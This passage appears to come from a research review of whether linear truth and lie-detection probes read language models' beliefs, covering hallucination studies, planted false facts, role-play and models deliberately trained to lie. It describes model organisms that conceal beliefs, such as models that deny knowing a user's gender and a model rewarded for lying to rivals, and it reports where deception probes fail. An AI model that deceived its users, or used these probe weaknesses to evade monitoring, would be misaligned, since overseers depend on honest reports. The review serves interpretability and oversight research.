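To test whether a probe reads a model's beliefs, researchers need separate evidence of what the model believes. Ren and colleagues, for example, ask neutral questions and check the answers for consistency, and they found that larger models pass these checks more often. This approach can identify mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones, as long as researchers keep the questions the model gets wrong.

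*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) groups the possible evidence of a model's belief into three kinds: the model's behaviour, its internal states, and how someone instilled the belief. Internal evidence is awkward for testing a probe because it relies on another readout that may share the probe's weaknesses. Behavioural evidence also has risks. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably doesn't change its belief, but including part of the answer might.

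Cooney and colleagues wanted test models that say one thing and believe another. Developers had already trained many models to do this, but a survey of seven families found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just have learned to produce the sentence.

The researchers therefore trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some of these, for example, treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. To create the training data, the researchers gave the original model a prompt describing this behaviour and collected its answers, including its written reasoning. Another model made small corrections, and the researchers then trained the original model on the corrected answers without the prompt. In the tests, they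 kept only responses in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

The models had been trained on such reasoning, so it might not reflect what drives their answers. Cooney and colleagues therefore used new tasks in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it. One task is translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the participle depends on the speaker's gender. Models trained to assume a particular gender did so in 60% of such cases with the older Qwen version and 78% with the newer one. Even a perfectly stable belief would not produce 100%, because many of the tasks have acceptable answers that don't depend on gender. An earlier model trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time.

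An existing probe for deception had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies, but only 0.52 on the new test models. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold no longer separated the two well. A probe trained on the model's reply to "did you lie in the last message?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

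Another AI model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the selection of responses gave it an advantage. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this approach, since proving that a model secretly believes something is a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore verify only lies that some method can already detect. A test set built this way would leave out beliefs that never appear in a model's reasoning or behaviour, and those beliefs might also be harder for probes to detect.

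## Evidence that probes follow the model's mistakes

At the last layer, the logit lens returns the model's own output. If a model confidently names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the lens's top token at that layer must be "Sydney". Earlier layers might still reveal the error, for example if wrong answers appeared later than correct ones. A truth probe might also classify the answer as false, because it doesn't read the hidden state through the model's output step.

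### Right and wrong answers under the lens

Researchers often call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared right and wrong answers about the same fact. They wrote several prompts per fact, more than 30,000 in all, and kept the facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right with one wording and wrong with another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When asked a question about Barrow's professional field, it answered that this was not clear.

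They then followed the first token of each answer through the layers at the last position. For each relation, they found the layer before the last at which the token ranked highest most often. These are the averages over relations:

| Token followed | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, on prompts the model got right | 78% | 93% |
| Correct answer, on prompts the model got wrong | 31% | 57% |
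| Wrong answer, on prompts the model got wrong | 68% | 93% |

When the model was wrong, the correct answer usually never ranked first at any layer, although in some cases it did and later layers suppressed it. Correct answers became readable around layer 20 of 32, and wrong ones only in the last two layers. A linear classifier trained on the curves from the logit lens and the tuned lens distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 88% accuracy in this model and 82% to 88% in three others.

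These differences may be weak evidence about mistaken beliefs. When Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 errors by hand, only about half named a wrong entity, and the rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies. The curve for "not", as in "not clear", could easily differ from the curve for "mathematics" for reasons unrelated to truth. The dataset also includes only facts that the model sometimes gets right, so it leaves out settled mistakes. If a model always placed the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, for example, the tower would not be in the dataset.

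Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Each pair was a base model and a version that its developers had trained further to follow instructions. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors, and the instruction-tuned versions made 560 to 2,061. The chat format explains only part of this increase. When Huang and colleagues also gave three of the pairs plain text to complete, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

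Huang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to Mistral-7B's confident answers. They included wrong answers only if the tuned model repeated them when sampled again. The curves for right and wrong answers largely overlapped. In both groups, the top token settled only in the last 15% of the layers. The wrong answer's lead in logits stayed close to zero before that point and then grew to more than 4. The correct answer ranked first in fewer than 4% of the errors. They conclude that the hidden states give no early warning of a confident error.

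The lens can't fully support that conclusion, because a difference could exist in directions it doesn't read. But the comparison suggests that Jiang and colleagues' classifier had largely detected confidence, since most of the difference between the curves for right and wrong answers disappears when the model is equally confident in both.

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is an apparent exception. Its detector uses the logit lens to read the attention output, the MLP output and the hidden state at every layer, and records the entropy of each reading. A small neural network trained on these entropies separated correct from hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 across three models and four sets of questions. However, Yang and colleagues didn't match the correct and hallucinated answers for confidence, and for at least some of the questions, the wrong answers came from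 the dataset instead of the model. A model is likely to be uncertain when it reads an answer it would not have given, and that uncertainty is weak evidence about the mistakes it makes itself.

In some errors, the right answer remains readable. *TRACE* (2026) reports one TruthfulQA question on which 15 models were wrong at the last layer after their earlier layers had supported a truthful answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used three readouts and found that the first token of the correct answer was decodable in a substantial share of wrong answers. Their test requires the correct token to score higher than up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. It doesn't have to score higher than the wrong answer the model chose, so a model can pass and still favour its mistake at every layer.

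### Two ways to get a fact wrong

Geva and colleagues described recall as a process in which the model first enriches its representation of the subject and then extracts the requested attribute. Either step can fail. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to find which step had failed. They read the MLP outputs at the subject position and checked whether the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer. If it did, they attributed the mistake to extraction, and if it didn't, to enrichment.

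Extraction accounted for 78% of the errors in Llama-2-7B and 70% in Pythia-6.9B, but only 33% in GPT-J. In the extraction errors, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. The errors that Yu and colleagues attributed to enrichment tended to involve obscure subjects and nonsensical answers.

The exact shares depend on a lenient test. If the correct answer's rank were random and independent at each of Llama-2's 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once in 27.5% of cases (1 − 0.99³² = 0.275). The contrast is still useful for testing truth probes, because a model that links a person to the wrong place is much closer to having a mistaken belief than one that has never learned anything about the person and can only guess.

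### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether detectors can recognise both types of error. They illustrate the difference with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training data. A model relying on that association may say that Obama was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu. If it knows nothing about a certain Brenda Johnston, on the other hand, it may fill in "Portland" as a birthplace that has nothing to do with her. (They also give "Obama studied in Chicago" as a correct use of the association. This is itself an error of the same type, because Obama taught there but studied elsewhere.)

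The experiment's 12,293 queries, built from Wikidata, asked about different relations: people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Cheang and colleagues first separated correct from incorrect answers. For each incorrect answer, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the output distribution changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They then sorted the errors, using the average change for correct answers as the threshold. Errors above the threshold, which depend on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does, are "associated hallucinations", and those below it are "unassociated hallucinations".

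| Model | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

They then trained classifiers to separate correct answers from one type of error at a time, with 1,000 examples of each. They also tried two simple scores, the probability of the answer and the subject's popularity, measured by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. The AUROC values were:

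| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject position | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

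Every signal detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. Page views alone detected Llama's unassociated errors almost as well as a trained probe did. This suggests that the probes mostly detect whether the model has learned something about the subject, not whether its answer is true.

Teaching a model to decline questions gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to one type of error and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that had led to that type of error, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions, even when they had led to the same type of error.

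The way they sorted the errors may partly explain these results. They selected associated errors for their strong dependence on the subject, so it is no surprise that these errors resemble correct answers in that respect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results and report several other checks:

- Corrupting the hidden states at the subject and last positions changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated ones.
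- In Llama's middle layers, the subject's hidden states were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers. For associated errors, they were about the same length as for correct answers.
- Among the least popular subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%.
- At layer 25, last-position states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within the correct answers and within the associated errors, compared with 0.5 within the unassociated errors.

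The first check is not fully independent, because corrupting the subject's state removes the same information that the blocked attention would have carried. The lengths and page views are better evidence, because Cheang and colleagues can measure both without looking at the output.

More generally, sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject makes the groups alike in that one respect, but it wouldn't remove a separate signal for truth. If the hidden states had contained a strong one, a classifier trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 associated errors should have found it. The best AUROC was 0.69, so there may be a weak signal. The last-position classifier used only the final layer, so a probe on the middle layers might do better.

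Associated errors are less clearly beliefs, because Cheang and colleagues didn't check whether the model's answers to related questions agreed. They did sample five answers to some of the questions and use the consistency of those answers to detect errors. On Llama, this method's AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. The model therefore repeated its associated errors almost as reliably as its correct answers, as one would expect if many of those errors were settled mistakes.

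### When a model takes an answer back

In that experiment, Cheang and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kind of error. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) instead trained truth probes on ordinary questions and applied them to errors the models had made elsewhere. They then compared the probes' scores with what the models did next.

One set of questions used prompts such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", to which a model might wrongly answer "Hillary Clinton". Yang and Jia separately asked the model where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such questions contradicted it, so the model had enough knowledge to reject every error in the test set. Another set named a celebrity's little-known parent and asked for a child of that parent.

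They next gave the model the question and its own answer, and let it continue writing. A retraction is an immediate acknowledgement that the answer was wrong. The three chat models retracted only between 1.5% and 26% of their wrong answers.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 correct and incorrect answers from three general question sets, none of which involved retractions. On the models' own answers, the probes were poor at separating right from wrong but much better at predicting retractions. The models tended to keep answers that the probe scored as true and retract those it scored as false, whether or not the score was accurate.

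Yang and Jia also tested whether the hidden states that the probes read affect what the model does. They computed the difference between the mean hidden states for correct and incorrect answers, then added it to, or subtracted it from, the hidden state at the last token of a new answer. Subtracting it made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones. Adding it reduced retractions to almost zero. The effect held for all three models and both sets of questions.

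Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after its answer. On the questions with two conditions, such as being a politician and being born in New York, Llama-3.1-8B stopped right after answering 74% of the time. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 0.2%, and adding it raised the rate to 99%. A model that continues may write down Clinton's birthplace and identify the contradiction. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B almost never stopped right after answering these questions, even without steering.

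The probes in this experiment followed the models' mistakes, but not their beliefs under this report's definition. The answer that Clinton was born in New York contradicts both the facts and the model's belief, since the model rejects it when asked directly. The probe still often scores it as right. Yang and Jia call what the probe reads a "momentary" belief, meaning what the model accepts while it is writing. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar result in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. A probe trained after the model's first answer and then left unchanged followed whichever answer the model kept after the user replied.

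The steering result alone doesn't show that the model holds even a momentary belief. The vector might represent a tendency to defend or abandon what was just written, which would also affect retractions. But this interpretation needs an explanation of why a vector learned from other people's questions and from wrong answers written by GPT-4 would represent that tendency.

### Facts planted by the experimenter

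In all these studies, researchers had to infer a model's beliefs from its answers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to create false beliefs themselves, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model's belief matches the truth before the intervention, and if the intervention works, only the belief changes.

This is the cleanest of the tests discussed here because the statement "Cakes normally bake at 450°F" keeps the same wording, topic and truth value throughout. A probe that reads the truth should classify it as false before and after, while a probe that reads the model's belief should change its classification. The experimenter can also create cases where belief and truth differ, instead of searching for natural mistakes that may all involve obscure subjects.

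Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods:

1. Prompting places a persuasive description of the false fact in the model's instructions. They wrote 20 versions for each fact and used the most effective.
2. Mechanistic editing changes selected weights so that a subject leads to a different object.
3. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

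They then trained logistic regression probes on 200 true and false statements about general knowledge, using layer 35 of the altered model. They counted a planted fact as successful only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false.

Both prompting and document training achieved this for most facts, and often failed only on the most blatant falsehoods. The probes were trained on accurate labels, and the planted statements were still false, so the probes can't have been detecting truth itself. They had learned a distinction that normally matches the truth but shifts when someone changes what the model accepts as true.

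The methods differed much more in how the models behaved. After document training, a model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and it usually defended the claim through four rounds of debate. When told that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, it seldom dropped the claim. Prompted models also used the planted facts in practical tasks, but often abandoned them when challenged in these ways. Mechanistic editing produced no coherent belief.

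The results for prompting therefore match those on retraction. A prompted model treats the claim as true only while nothing challenges it, but the probe classifies the claim as true. In the GPT-J experiment with Oslo, by contrast, the attribute lens often still ranked London first, probably because it reads what the model associates with England, not whether the model treats the claim as true.

The standard probes might also have missed a trace of the original knowledge. To look for one, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 genuine facts that they hadn't planted. They trained "adversarial" probes to separate true from false across these topics, leaving one topic out each time for testing. These probes learned from examples of planted falsehoods that such statements are false. The table shows the results for document training:

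| Type of falsehood | Example | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS group | Usually accepted | Missed all of them |
| Event before the training data ends | A golfer rejected a move to a rival tour | Usually accepted | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Usually accepted | Detected |
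| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Accepted less often | Detected |

The first row is a weak test of a changed belief, because the original model had no information against these claims and already treated many of them as plausible. The second row is more persuasive because the model had learned the correct version in its original training, yet in three of five cases probes of this type could no longer distinguish the planted version from genuine knowledge.

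The detected falsehoods are harder to interpret. The model may still partly disbelieve them, and in some cases it behaves as if it does. After training on the inverse cube law, it used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text containing it. But a probe could also detect a by-product of the training. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and that one adversarial probe relied partly on a feature for how normal a text is. They had included true planted facts to reduce this problem, and they warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a claim.

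### Predicting an error from the question

So far, probes have mostly labeled the model's mistakes as true. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite. Their probes predict whether a model will answer correctly before it writes anything. If that works, the hidden states must contain some information about the model's errors.

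They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, then let the model answer and labelled the state by whether the answer was correct. The labels for an ordinary truth probe instead mark whether a statement is true. The probe is the difference between the mean hidden state for correct answers and the mean for incorrect ones.

The researchers trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on other sets. As a comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question's text from a separate model, so that it could judge how hard a question looked but had no access to the hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROC values across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

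| Questions | Probe | Classifier using only the text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same source as training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The probe transferred well to most factual questions and to simple arithmetic, usually better than the text classifier did. A few hundred training examples were enough for a robust result. On GSM8K, however, the probe performed close to chance in most models, possibly because a model solves these problems over several written steps and may not have made many of its errors yet when it finishes reading the question.

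The probe is applied before the model answers, so it can't be detecting whether an answer is true. It might anticipate the answer, but a simpler explanation, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also suggest, is that the direction represents the model's confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, even though the prompt asked for a specific format, and these questions scored even lower than those the models tried to answer and got wrong. Among the correct answers, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, whose birth years are easy to find in any large collection of text. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882.

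A probe for confidence can reach a high AUROC without detecting any mistaken beliefs. Of Llama-3-8B's errors in the study by Cheang and colleagues, 16% were associated errors and 84% unassociated ones. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.93 for the unassociated errors but can only guess on the associated ones. On all the errors together, its AUROC would be

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.86.

That is near the top of the range for the question-only probes. The datasets for those probes may contain a different mix of errors, which the researchers didn't sort this way. But Cheang and colleagues' classifiers also read the hidden states before the model answered, and their AUROC fell to between 0.57 and 0.69 on associated errors. The success of question-only probes is therefore compatible with the other results. These probes can often detect when a model lacks the answer, but there is little evidence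 that they can detect when it will give a wrong answer with confidence.

### Why a model answers about things that don't exist

A model that lacks a fact often gives a plausible answer instead of declining to answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, propose an explanation based on the linear readouts of Hernandez and colleagues. If a model finds a landmark's country by applying roughly the same linear map to every landmark, that map will also return a country for a landmark the model has never encountered.

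The toy model shows how this could happen. Its map for "is in the city of" swaps the two entries of the subject's state. Suppose an invented landmark has the state (2.5, 1.5), which is not the state of any real place. The map turns this into (1.5, 2.5), and the output step gives "Rome" a probability of 0.72. No step in the calculation checks whether the model has learned anything about the landmark.

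To test the idea, Lu and colleagues wrote questions about invented subjects for 15 relations, with 200 questions for each. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination, and the only correct response was to decline. For example, a model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. They measured the linearity of each relation separately, on real facts. They fitted a map from subject states s to object states o, then tested how much closer it brought new subjects to their objects:

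linearity = average of [ cos(W s + b, o) − cos(s, o) ].

All four main models tended to hallucinate more on the more linear of the 15 relations (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). On real subjects, wrong answers were also more often of a plausible type when the relation was more linear (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For example, a model might wrongly attribute a product to Nike, which does make products, but invent a father for the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. When models did answer questions about real subjects, they were also right more often on the more linear relations. The same structure may therefore help a model recall facts and make it easier for the model to invent them.

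Lu and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal mechanism. Relations such as a landmark's country have relatively few common answers, which are easy to guess for other reasons, and the study's statistical controls can't fully rule this out. A more direct test would be to change the map inside a model and see whether the model then declines to answer more often.

If they are right, the unassociated errors that Cheang and colleagues detected so easily may not be typical. Three of the four relations in that study link people to their parents or spouses, and at least the one for fathers is far from linear. A model has no simple map that could produce an unknown person's father, so its internal states may differ considerably between guessing and recalling a fact. But an invented landmark's country might come from the same map as a real one's, which could make the guess harder to detect with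 a probe.

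## Readings that are neither truth nor belief

A probe that labels a model's mistakes as true can't be detecting truth, but it isn't necessarily detecting belief. If a model treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is probably also likely text, a reply the model would give, and a claim many people would accept. To find out whether the probe detects belief or one of these other properties, researchers need to test it on sentences where they differ.

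### Statements that sound true

A chat model usually gives its true answers a higher probability than its false ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared honest answers from Llama 3.3 70B with false ones it gave while playing a character. The honest answer was more probable in 83% of pairs, so a probe trained on such answers could do well just by picking up on probability.

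They then reversed this relationship with a quiz on simple facts about numbers, in which only wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, the model assigned almost all of the probability to the wrong answer. A probe that tracked likelihood would get an AUROC near 0 on this quiz. Two probes trained on plain true and false statements scored 0.98 and 1.00, so they weren't relying on likelihood. Of seven probes trained in other ways, six scored between 0.40 and 0.79.

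A statement can also sound plausible in a broader sense, as superseded scientific theories often do. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used such statements to test whether a model playing a historical figure comes to represent that figure's beliefs as true. For each of 15 characters, the study compared false claims the character would have accepted with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves".

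Sturgeon and colleagues trained truth probes on plain text, and the probes transferred well to ordinary facts in chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. These results don't settle what a score means for an old theory, which is a plausible falsehood rather than a simple factual error. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

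To check whether the truth probe was reading what a character would endorse, they trained a second probe to separate the claims Darwin and the others would accept from those they would reject. It reached 95% accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's (the cosine was −0.003). Perpendicular directions can still give correlated scores, because the entries of a hidden state vary together, so the average scores are more direct evidence. The truth probe's average score was −1.10 for false claims the characters would accept, −0.97 for false claims they would reject, and 0.41 for true claims they would accept.

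When the model took on a character, the falsehoods that the character believed lost less of their score than the others did, but they didn't move far towards the truth. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the believed falsehoods averaged 0.43 in Llama after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. The fine-tuning had raised them by only 0.05, so most of the 0.43 has nothing to do with the role and isn't evidence of half-belief. It may reflect how the statements sound.

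The model's behaviour pointed the same way. When challenged on a claim it had just made in character, the fine-tuned model defended it 14% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompts, examples and fine-tuning of this kind change what a model says with little change in what it represents as true. Two other kinds of training went deeper:

- Open Character Training, which teaches a model a character's values and has it write about itself in character, raised the believed falsehoods by 0.12. The model defended 62% of them.
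- Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model misaligned far outside medicine, raised false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. The model defended 56% of false claims across all the topics tested.

On this evidence, role-playing models don't usually believe their lines, but some training can change that. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, used prompts that did change the probes' outputs. Those prompts contained arguments that a particular claim was true, whereas a role only gives the model a reason to say it.

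### Text that should not matter

In the role-play study, some of the effect in Llama came from having any text before the statement. There, 32 questions and answers about a character's life shielded that character's false beliefs by 0.88 points relative to other falsehoods. Answers about other people's lives shielded them by 0.67 points, and encyclopedia facts by 0.33 to 0.36. In Qwen, only the character's own biography had a positive effect. The Llama figures are hard to interpret because they come from layer 30, where the probe ranked ordinary facts in chat format no better than chance.

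Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured the effect of context more directly. One question was whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. They put relevant facts before the answer, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere. With these facts, a logistic regression probe on Llama 2 7B, trained without them, gave right answers an average probability of 0.78 and wrong answers 0.24. Without the facts, the average over all answers was 0.50.

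A reader of belief should respond to relevant evidence like this, but not to noise. They therefore replaced the facts with random characters or with unrelated statements, and calculated

error = | p(after irrelevant text) − p(alone) | / | p(after relevant facts) − p(alone) |.

An error of 1 means that irrelevant text moves the probe as much as real evidence does. The average error for this probe was 1.04 with random characters and 0.90 with unrelated statements. Training a probe on text that included the relevant facts reduced the errors to 0.52 and 0.58.

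Irrelevant text also changed the model's own judgement, which Schouten and colleagues measured by comparing its probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect". The errors were 0.96 and 0.90. The probe may therefore have accurately measured an unstable judgement, but a judgement that changes with irrelevant text still isn't a belief in the sense used here.

The direction seems to play a part in the model's reasoning. In Llama 2 13B, moving the hidden states of the relevant facts towards "false" lowered the probability of answers that followed from those facts by about ten percentage points.

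### Someone else's opinion

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels, using a loss that any yes-or-no property can satisfy. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that for any probe, another probe with the same loss gives whatever set of answers one chooses. Swapping p(yes) and p(no) for a question doesn't change the loss, so a researcher could reverse the probe's answer to every question about France and leave the rest alone.

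Opinions are a more realistic problem than random words like "Banana", because they follow the rule the method relies on. If Alice thinks a film review is positive, she doesn't also think it is negative. Representing what different people believe would also help a model predict the text they write. Adding more consistency requirements might not help, because a coherent character's opinions would meet them too.

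Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews followed at random by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. The unsupervised probes classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but when the prompt included Alice's opinion, they predicted her opinion accurately and failed to classify the reviews.

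Each prompt contains Alice's verdict and then a second one, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could simply detect whether the two words match, without representing Alice at all. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by leaving out Alice's opinion of the final text. She identifies the topics of several earlier texts, but always gets companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. When the final text was about a company, nearly half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search predicted the wrong answer she would have given, although they differed from the others only in their random starting values.

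In that experiment, though, Alice also answers the questions, so the prompt makes her opinion the likely reply. The probes may therefore have been predicting the model's output.

### When the output matches the truth

Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. But a probe trained this way could still learn a quantity other than truth if it matches the labels on every training example. For instance, if a model answers every training question correctly, the probe could learn to predict the model's output instead of whether an answer is true.

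Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated the two by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a total only if its first digit is one too high. They trained 96 such models, one for each combination of 8 base models and 12 datasets.

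Probes trained on Alice's prompts were tested on Bob's, using only questions on which the two would disagree. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe's scores fully agree with the correct answers, and 0 means that they fully agree with Bob's. Probes in the middle layers usually still matched the correct answers, but those in later layers sometimes matched Bob's instead.

To compare methods, Mallen and colleagues calculated

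share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

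The last layer still encoded the correct answer when the model gave Bob's answer. A probe trained on that layer with Bob's prompts and correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts. So a late-layer probe trained on Alice's prompts switched to Bob's answers even though the model still encoded the correct ones.

These results don't separate truth from belief, because the fine-tuning taught the models the correct answers as well as Bob's errors. Several datasets also contain questions about whether Bob *thinks* a claim is true. Answering "yes" to such a question may be an accurate report of Bob's opinion rather than a false statement about the world.

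Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied an extreme case of the same ambiguity. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On every ally trial, the true value and the answer the task requires are the same, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". On rival trials they are opposites. For any probe trained only on ally trials, therefore,

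AUROC(required answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

on the rival trials. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. A score that far below chance shows that the probe has followed the answer, and says nothing about whether the true value is still there in some other direction.

A toy hidden state shows how this can happen in late layers but not in middle ones. Let t be 1 or −1 for the true value and a be 1 or −1 for the answer. Suppose a layer holds the state (t, s·a), where s is the strength with which it represents the answer. On ally trials a equals t, so the states are (1, s) and (−1, −s), and both the difference of means and regularised logistic regression give a direction along (1, s). On a rival trial a equals −t, and the score is

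t − s²t = (1 − s²) t.

In a middle layer, where the model has barely begun to prepare its answer, s might be 0.5. The score is then 0.75t, and the probe ranks every trial correctly. In a late layer, s might be 2, so the score becomes −3t and the AUROC drops from 1 to 0, although the first entry still holds the true value. If the training data also include rival trials labelled with the true value, the answer cancels out of the difference of means, and the direction becomes (1, 0).

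A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards to play this game lied to rivals on every trial tested, and it showed the same pattern. The ally-trained probe's AUROC reached 1.000 in earlier layers, began to fall around the middle of the model, and ended at 0.006 in the last layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 from layer 4 to the last layer.

Testing on additional honest answers wouldn't reveal the problem. Jayabahu applied two probes to the same prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on that prompt and one on a different prompt. Both were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

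The successful probe may only be reading a copy of the value given in the prompt. In a variant where Gemma had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This suggests that the probe can also read an inferred value, but the model in this test lied on only some of the rival trials. The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples. Training it requires labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model may not have. The model also did not clearly use the probe's direction, since pushing the hidden states along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

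### Default belief under role-play

Role-play makes "belief" ambiguous, because a model can answer as a doctor in one conversation and as a flat-earther in the next. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as the position that its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. Under their definition, any statement that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if it fits the character the model is playing.

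In one study, three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as the assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a conspiracy theorist asked about the Moon landing. The researchers then tested eight earlier probes and a version of one of them adapted to chat. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In a second test, they placed both answers after the character's prompt, which made the truthful answer the less likely one and the one that failed to follow instructions.

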